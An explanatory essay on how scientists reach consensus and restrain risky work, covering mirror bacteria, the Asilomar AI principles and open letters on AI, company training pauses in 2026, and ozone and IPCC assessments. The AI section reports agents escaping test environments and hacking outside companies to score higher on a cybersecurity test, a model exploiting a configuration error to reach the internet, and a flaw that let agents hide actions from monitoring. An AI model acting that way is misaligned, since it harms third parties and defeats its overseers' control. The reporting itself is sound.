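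Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack mirror bacteria. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which Adamala and colleagues accept would be a handicap. But they point out that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror bacteria might not starve. They could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

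They also considered whether precautions like those of Asilomar would be enough. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and once the bacterium existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. They therefore recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders announce they won't pay for it. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, to continue without new restrictions.

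### Meetings, institutions and doubters

The signatories spent 2025 looking for wider support. In February they held a meeting at Asilomar, after which nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Larger conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies did their own study of the question. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that year that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

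Official bodies have since begun to take positions. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article from kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences, and that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating it. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September. The US policy of July 2026, which divides virologists, contains the most concrete measure so far. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among the things that make a biological agent more harmful, so federal agencies may not fund it. This was one of the main requests of the mirror life group.

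The dissenters mostly question the evidence or the timing, and few seem to defend building mirror bacteria. According to kz24.news, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. This is a fair point, since nobody has ever observed a mirror organism and the warning rests on inference from its parts. 虎嗅网 reports that other scientists think it is too early for a ban.

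Biologists will know more in ten years and could write a more precise rule then, but waiting could also give opposition time to develop. Looking back on Asilomar after 25 years, Paul Berg credited its success to having settled the matter before "an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", in remarks reprinted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. By the time the Cambridge Working Group asked for a conference like Asilomar, the flu experiments already had determined defenders.

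### Why mirror life was easier to agree on

Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their viruses, written their papers and trained staff to continue the work when critics asked them to stop. By contrast, nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the few scientists who wanted to had other projects, such as ordinary synthetic cells, that the warning does not cover. Giving up a distant goal was a loss for them, but it did not force them to close their laboratories.

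The benefits of mirror life research were also easier to separate from the danger. Chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living mirror cell, so patients would lose little from a ban on creating such cells. Supporters of the flu experiments claimed that they needed the dangerous virus itself to learn what they wanted to know, which would make the benefit inseparable from the risk.

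This helps explain how the 38 scientists could agree without putting a number on the risk. If an experiment might irreversibly harm much of life on Earth and offers little that other methods cannot, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 can both oppose it. The flu researchers and their critics could not agree this way, because whether those experiments were worth doing depended on the estimated risk. The mirror life group mainly agreed on a limit, and its members' estimates of the danger may still differ widely.

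Under Miller's tests, their agreement also deserves more trust than either of the 2014 statements. The group came from many disciplines and several countries, and some members argued against their own long-term plans. Convenience is therefore less likely to explain their agreement, though all 38 relied on much the same indirect evidence and could have made the same mistake.

It also helped that scientists could easily name what they were giving up. A self-reproducing mirror cell either exists or does not, whereas "gain of function" covers a range of experiments with no natural boundary, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show. The boundary is less clear for the steps leading up to a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggest monitoring who buys the chemical building blocks. The two signatories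 in Think Global Health concede that nobody yet knows exactly what such rules should be or how to enforce them. A drug company that wants cheaper mirror proteins may one day need some of the components that a biosecurity expert wants to forbid, and scientists on both sides of the question would then have careers and money at stake.

Making a mirror bacterium would take years of expensive research and unusual chemicals, so for now funders and suppliers have more power over this work than they had over He Jiankui's. That power will shrink as the technology improves. 虎嗅网 reports that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life.

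## The Asilomar AI Principles and open letters on AI

AI researchers made an early attempt to agree on the direction of their field at a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited AI developers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Unlike the organisers of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, the institute kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a speaker's words without permission.

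The meeting led to an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, with a list of research priorities attached. More than 70 people signed at first, including the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and all three co-founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now shows 11,251 signatures, though nobody counted the people who declined.

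The signatories claimed "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily", which few people would have disputed. They also asked for more research on making AI safe and useful. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended the meeting and signed the letter, announced $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. He might have given the money without the letter, but it went to the work the letter described. This success was also easy, since nobody had to give anything up.

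### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the institute held another meeting, at Asilomar, to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for their field. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the participants arrived at a set of principles. Before the meeting, the organisers collected opinions from existing reports on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the people who were coming. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants.

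The participants came from universities, companies and groups that study AI risk. Several were from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spoke about how governance strategies interact with the problem of controlling AI. Researchers at IBM and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also endorsed the principles. CSER, whose director attended, soon reported that the principles had more than 1,500 signatures.

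Disagreeing was probably easier in a survey than in the show of hands in 1975. But the 90 per cent threshold applied to each principle separately. If a tenth of participants had rejected each of the 23 principles, and the rejections had been spread evenly, every participant would have rejected at least two. Leaving out every principle that fell short also guaranteed that the published list would look nearly unanimous, whatever else participants had argued about.

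Some of the agreement was also only verbal. One principle is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought this meant that researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted it as a matter of scientific caution, but complained that it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon. He worried much more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI. Both men could endorse the sentence for much the same reason that rival groups could endorse the Cairo document on population.

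Events have since tested two of the principles. The principle on races reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Nine years later, employees of competing AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The companies had cooperated on some safety matters but were plainly racing. The Asilomar participants had not said which standards they meant or who would check compliance.

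The other principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve themselves in ways that could quickly make them much more capable. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this kind of self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The principle does not define "strict", so it is hard to say whether the companies' precautions qualified. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards.

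The Future of Life Institute calls the Asilomar principles one of the most influential sets of AI governance principles, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab says they still inform discussions of safety. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, which did not oblige any company to follow them.

### Dozens of similar lists

By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had written many more lists of AI principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of them that year in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found eleven themes, but none appeared in every document. The most common, transparency, appeared in 73. Documents that used the same word often differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it. About half of the documents mentioned doing good, but few defined it. Companies tended to write about benefits to their customers, while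 others wrote about benefits to everyone.

Agreement on principles may have little effect on what people do. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading professional society for computer scientists, changed people's decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven short scenarios. Those who had been shown the code beforehand gave answers that were not measurably different from those of the others. The study covered only a brief reading of the code and hypothetical cases. A code that an employer teaches and enforces by dismissal might work better.

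In 2023 leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and security. Two years later Bommasani and several colleagues scored sixteen companies on the public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent of the available points, but the average was about half. Eleven companies scored nothing on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Some of them may have protected their weights without publishing the details. A high score does not necessarily show that the commitments changed a company's conduct, because the company may have promised what it was going to do anyway.

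### The letters from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company the same year.

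The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, then published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demand that anyone could fail to meet.

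Two letters in 2025 made more specific demands. In September, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. In October, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

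Employees of the companies wrote the letter of July 2026. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark. They wanted help building the tools to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to do so. In September Pachocki and Clark also co-wrote a paper with Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company.

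| Text | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Bengio, Russell and Musk | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No major company announced such a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More public attention, but no specific demand to measure conduct against |
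| Call for red lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | US steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is much less than the letter asked for |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, many from outside science | A ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | No ban, though some members of the US Congress want one |
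| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research | An endorsement from OpenAI, and detailed proposals from Amodei |

Other groups have written statements too. Trade unions, Christian organisations and the Progressive Democrats of America, among others, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. These statements are some evidence of the public support that the superintelligence statement sets as a condition, but they do not add to the scientific evidence.

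### What critics made of the letters

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers, whose work the 2023 pause letter had cited, objected that the letter drew attention to hypothetical dangers and away from harm that AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. The surveys give this objection some support, since researchers agree much more about present harms than about extinction. But the letter also called for auditing and for companies to be liable for harm, and both would help against present harms.

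Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models provide far better evidence, so an extra year or two would be valuable now.

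This answer is good for alignment research but weaker for government. Officials could have spent 2023 working out how to verify a slowdown and who would have authority to order one, and neither task required a model that could deceive people. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wrote that the world still lacked the tools to pace progress across the industry.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Warnings that a product may be too powerful can also advertise it, and rules written with the leading companies can hold back smaller rivals. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article about Amodei's September essay, that some readers called the essay a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation. By Miller's standard, a warning only from people with shares in the companies would deserve little trust. But Hinton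 and Bengio, who have no such stake, have warned of the same dangers.

The July 2026 letter can also mean different things to different signatories. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added a personal comment that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but was more cautious, saying that AI may need pacing "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

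The signatories did not settle what a slowdown would cover either. Willison (2026) describes another letter from the same summer, in support of open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic did not sign it but published its own position, in which Amodei warned about misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks but denied ever having wanted a ban. A limit on automated AI research would have to deal with these models, since their makers cannot take back downloaded copies.

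### Waiting for a "broad scientific consensus"

The superintelligence statement resembles the 2015 statement on genome editing, which called for "broad societal consensus" before anyone made edited babies. The newer condition is better in one respect, because it separates safety from public support. Scientists can investigate whether people can build superintelligence safely, and pollsters can measure whether the public wants it.

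However, the signatories did not say which scientists would have to agree, or how many. If "broad" means 90 per cent, as at Asilomar in 2017, the condition is far from being met, because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. But a company could gather a panel of sympathetic experts and claim that their agreement met the condition. Miller's tests would help to expose such a panel, because its members would have similar interests and might all have relied on the company's data.

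The ban might also prevent researchers from ever getting the decisive evidence, if that requires building superintelligence. Supporters can answer that engineers could test methods of control on a series of weaker systems instead. If those methods kept failing, there would be no consensus and the ban would rightly stay. But such tests may never persuade researchers who think the danger appears only when a system is more capable than its testers, so by their standard the ban would probably be permanent.

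Like the condition on genome editing, this one has no legal force now. If a legislature copied it into law, a court or an agency would have to decide what it meant, and companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong interest in the decision.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that escaped from its test environment had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety.

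KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the other companies that had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar break-in a week later. Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

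In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

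Anthropic announced its next pause on 30 November, when Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the delay was for better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it.

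### Whether any letter changed conduct

OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins and escapes, which the company gave as its reasons. Altman said the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". By then, a letter calling for a pause had been public for more than three years without having that effect on him. In the 1974 moratorium, by contrast, biologists stopped their experiments on request, before anything had gone wrong. They all stopped together for seven months, while the AI companies stopped separately for days or weeks.

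Competition between the companies makes this hard to change. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, it loses customers and staff to the other. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The biologists faced less of this pressure because they needed to publish their results, whereas an AI company can sell a better model without explaining how the model was trained.

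Anthropic's delay is the pause that an agreement most plausibly influenced. Amodei had signed the July letter and used its title for his essays, and he announced the delay as part of the same plan. The delay also meant losing time against competitors. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

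There are other explanations for the delay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* points out that Anthropic had just floated on the stock market, and that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Both gave the company reasons to look careful. Its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though they had fallen the week before and may have been recovering anyway. The delay is real whatever the reason for it, but it is not good evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution hurt its share price.

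A six-week delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that doubled its pace and then stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic has delayed only one stage of its work, so it probably loses less progress than it would by stopping everything.

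In his September essay, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. OpenAI made the same commitment soon afterwards. Both companies have since admitted evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not given the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Even so, partial access is a change in conduct that outsiders can observe, and METR and Redwood have already found flaws at OpenAI in a pilot review. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, but bank supervisors have legal powers that these evaluators lack.

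### Laws or an agreement among companies

Governments did not welcome Amodei's September essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal, but that is not enough without a government's help, because some of the coordination Amodei wants would be legally difficult for competing companies.

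*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore calls for legislation. It would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, so that people could examine it first. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a waiting period, but *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) gives its length as 14 days. Amodei apparently thinks Anthropic can wait longer only if its competitors must do so too.

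Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits would be lost, and he thinks it can be built safely. Thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it, and never says whether he would support a pause that included every country. His answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

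A few hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, since people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman complain that their September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that they could not tell whether other companies were following comparable standards.

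They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language news article, explains the plan's weaknesses. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would verify it, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

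The two companies agree that developers should prove their safeguards before making models much more capable, but Amodei wants the law to enforce this and OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers. The record of voluntary principles supports legal enforcement. Some politicians want to go further. After Meta's AI chief warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither Amodei's plan nor hers, and Anthropic was due to decide in January whether its own precautions were good enough to start training.

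## Ozone and climate assessments

The biologists who signed moratoriums asked their own colleagues to change their work. Atmospheric scientists could not do this, because the factories, cars and power stations releasing the harmful gases belonged to other people. The scientists tried to agree on the evidence and left governments to decide how to respond. Governments acted on the ozone findings and nearly eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The climate findings are just as firm, but greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising.

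### From a calculation to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. The market was large. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* gives annual sales of 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans by 1968. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

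Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland also saw that CFCs take years to rise, which meant the damage would keep growing for some time after people stopped releasing them.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but estimates of the eventual loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at more than 16 per cent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. In 1985 governments adopted a convention that committed them to little beyond research. The same year Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

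Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed winds, others solar activity, and others chlorine reacting on the surface of ice clouds. Research aircraft were measuring chlorine over Antarctica that same month. The negotiators set the hole aside and agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They gave developing countries ten more years and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

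Negotiators were able to agree on the treaty before there was a consensus on the ozone hole. They relied on the basic chemistry, which few experts disputed by then, and on a judgement that waiting was risky because the gases last so long in the atmosphere.

Agreement on the cause came soon afterwards. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, published an analysis of the satellite and ground records. The panel found that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the populated northern latitudes between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It was still refusing to stop in early March 1988, but said it would within two weeks of the panel's announcement.

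### Assessments that could tighten the rules

Halving CFC production would not have been enough, because chlorine would have kept accumulating. But the protocol requires a scientific reassessment at least every four years, and it lets member countries tighten the controls on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. The 1990 meeting also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the phase-out.

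Scientists settle the wording of the ozone assessment themselves, without governments approving it line by line. For the latest assessment, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, authors submitted their second drafts in January 2026, outside experts reviewed them in April, and every cited paper had to be accepted for publication by June. A panel met in Geneva in July to review the summary, which is now out. The full report is due at the end of the year. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) counts hundreds of contributors and reviewers.

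KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under the treaty. An agreement is easier to enforce when outsiders can detect a breach, as they did in 2018, when atmospheric measurements revealed that someone was making CFC-11 again. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

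### When the ozone layer will recover

The most recent estimate is that the Antarctic ozone hole will recover by the 2070s, according to *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, a November 2026 news report carried by The Pulse of NH. The 2022 assessment expected a slightly earlier recovery, with ozone returning to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports these dates and was published by the World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessments.

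Scientists have had to push back the expected date of ozone recovery before. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the projected year for stratospheric chlorine to return to its pre-1980 level moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. The change comes partly from better models and partly from gases leaking out of old equipment.

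Another part comes from a loophole. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that more escapes. If this continues, they expect recovery in the middle latitudes to be delayed by about seven years (range six to eleven). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* gives the new date as about 2073. This is later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, apparently because the 2073 date refers to chlorine levels, and ozone outside the poles should recover before all the excess chlorine has gone.

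The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level. In earlier modelling, Newman and colleagues found that unrestricted growth in CFCs would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Compared with these estimates, the outcome looks good even with the delays.

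### Consensus, substitutes and a few producers

Scientists can't take all the credit for the controls on CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. It was also better placed than most rivals to sell replacements. A few companies could change the whole market. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also pointed to American self-interest. US officials estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country joined.

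But work on substitutes depended partly on the prospect of regulation. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s, cut the work back when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. The prospect of regulation depended on the science, so scientific research helped create the conditions that made the treaty cheap to comply with. Reimann told Chemistry World that the protocol succeeded because science, politics and industry worked closely together, which seems right. The consensus probably mattered most after 1987, when governments had to decide whether to go from halving CFCs to abolishing them.

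Low costs also explain why the treaty could expand. In 2016 its members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. KT Press reports that the cut should reach 80 per cent by 2047 and could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029 to pay for the cut. Governments agreed on only $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), compared with $965 million for the previous three years.

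### How the IPCC agrees on a sentence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Bommasani wants AI researchers to borrow from its methods, as do others who have proposed an IPCC for AI. The best-known sentence in the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change shows how those methods work: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

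Governments and scientific organisations nominated authors, and a bureau of experts chose 234 of them for their knowledge while balancing regions, disciplines and sexes. Those assessing human influence compared temperature records with two sets of climate simulations, one with greenhouse gases and other human factors and one with only natural factors such as volcanoes and the sun. Only the simulations with human factors reproduced the warming.

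Experts and governments sent more than 78,000 comments on drafts of the whole report, and the authors had to answer each one. They settled disagreements by discussion, without voting. Where the evidence did not support a firm statement, they used calibrated language. For probabilities, the IPCC's terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
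| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, so authors can say they have little confidence in a claim without inventing a probability for it. In experiments in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the probability terms to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

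In the last, political step, delegates from the member governments spent two weeks in July and August 2021 approving the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They could ask for different wording, but the authors could refuse any change that contradicted the underlying chapters. This veto protects the summary against false statements, and a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later.

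Governments can still leave things out despite the veto. In 2014 they removed charts from another summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping might have affected negotiations over who should cut most. They also cut most of a section on international cooperation. David Victor and Robert Stavins, who helped write the report, complained publicly. The full report kept the material, but far fewer people read it than the summary.

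### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC first attributed climate change to people in 1995, after a long argument in Madrid, where delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait tried to weaken the wording. The draft called the human influence "appreciable". The final version read, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised this to very likely in 2007. In 2013 it found it extremely likely that human influence as a whole was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 it stated, without attaching a probability, that people have warmed the planet. That statement didn't include an amount, but the same report gave a best estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming since the late nineteenth century. The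 observed warming was 1.06°C, so by this estimate people had caused practically all of it.

Several kinds of evidence supported the change. For example, greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, while a brighter sun should warm both. Measurements match the greenhouse pattern. Ben Santer, who led the work on the 1995 chapter, helped develop this "fingerprint" method. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, applies it to ozone.

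### Counting the papers

Other researchers have measured the consensus by counting published papers, which avoids the low response rates common in surveys. The historian Naomi Oreskes (2004) read 928 abstracts on global climate change published in scientific journals between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that people were changing the climate. The rest took no position, and none rejected the claim. Counting implied acceptance is the method's weak point, because a biologist who studies how warming affects a forest may accept the cause of the warming without having examined it.

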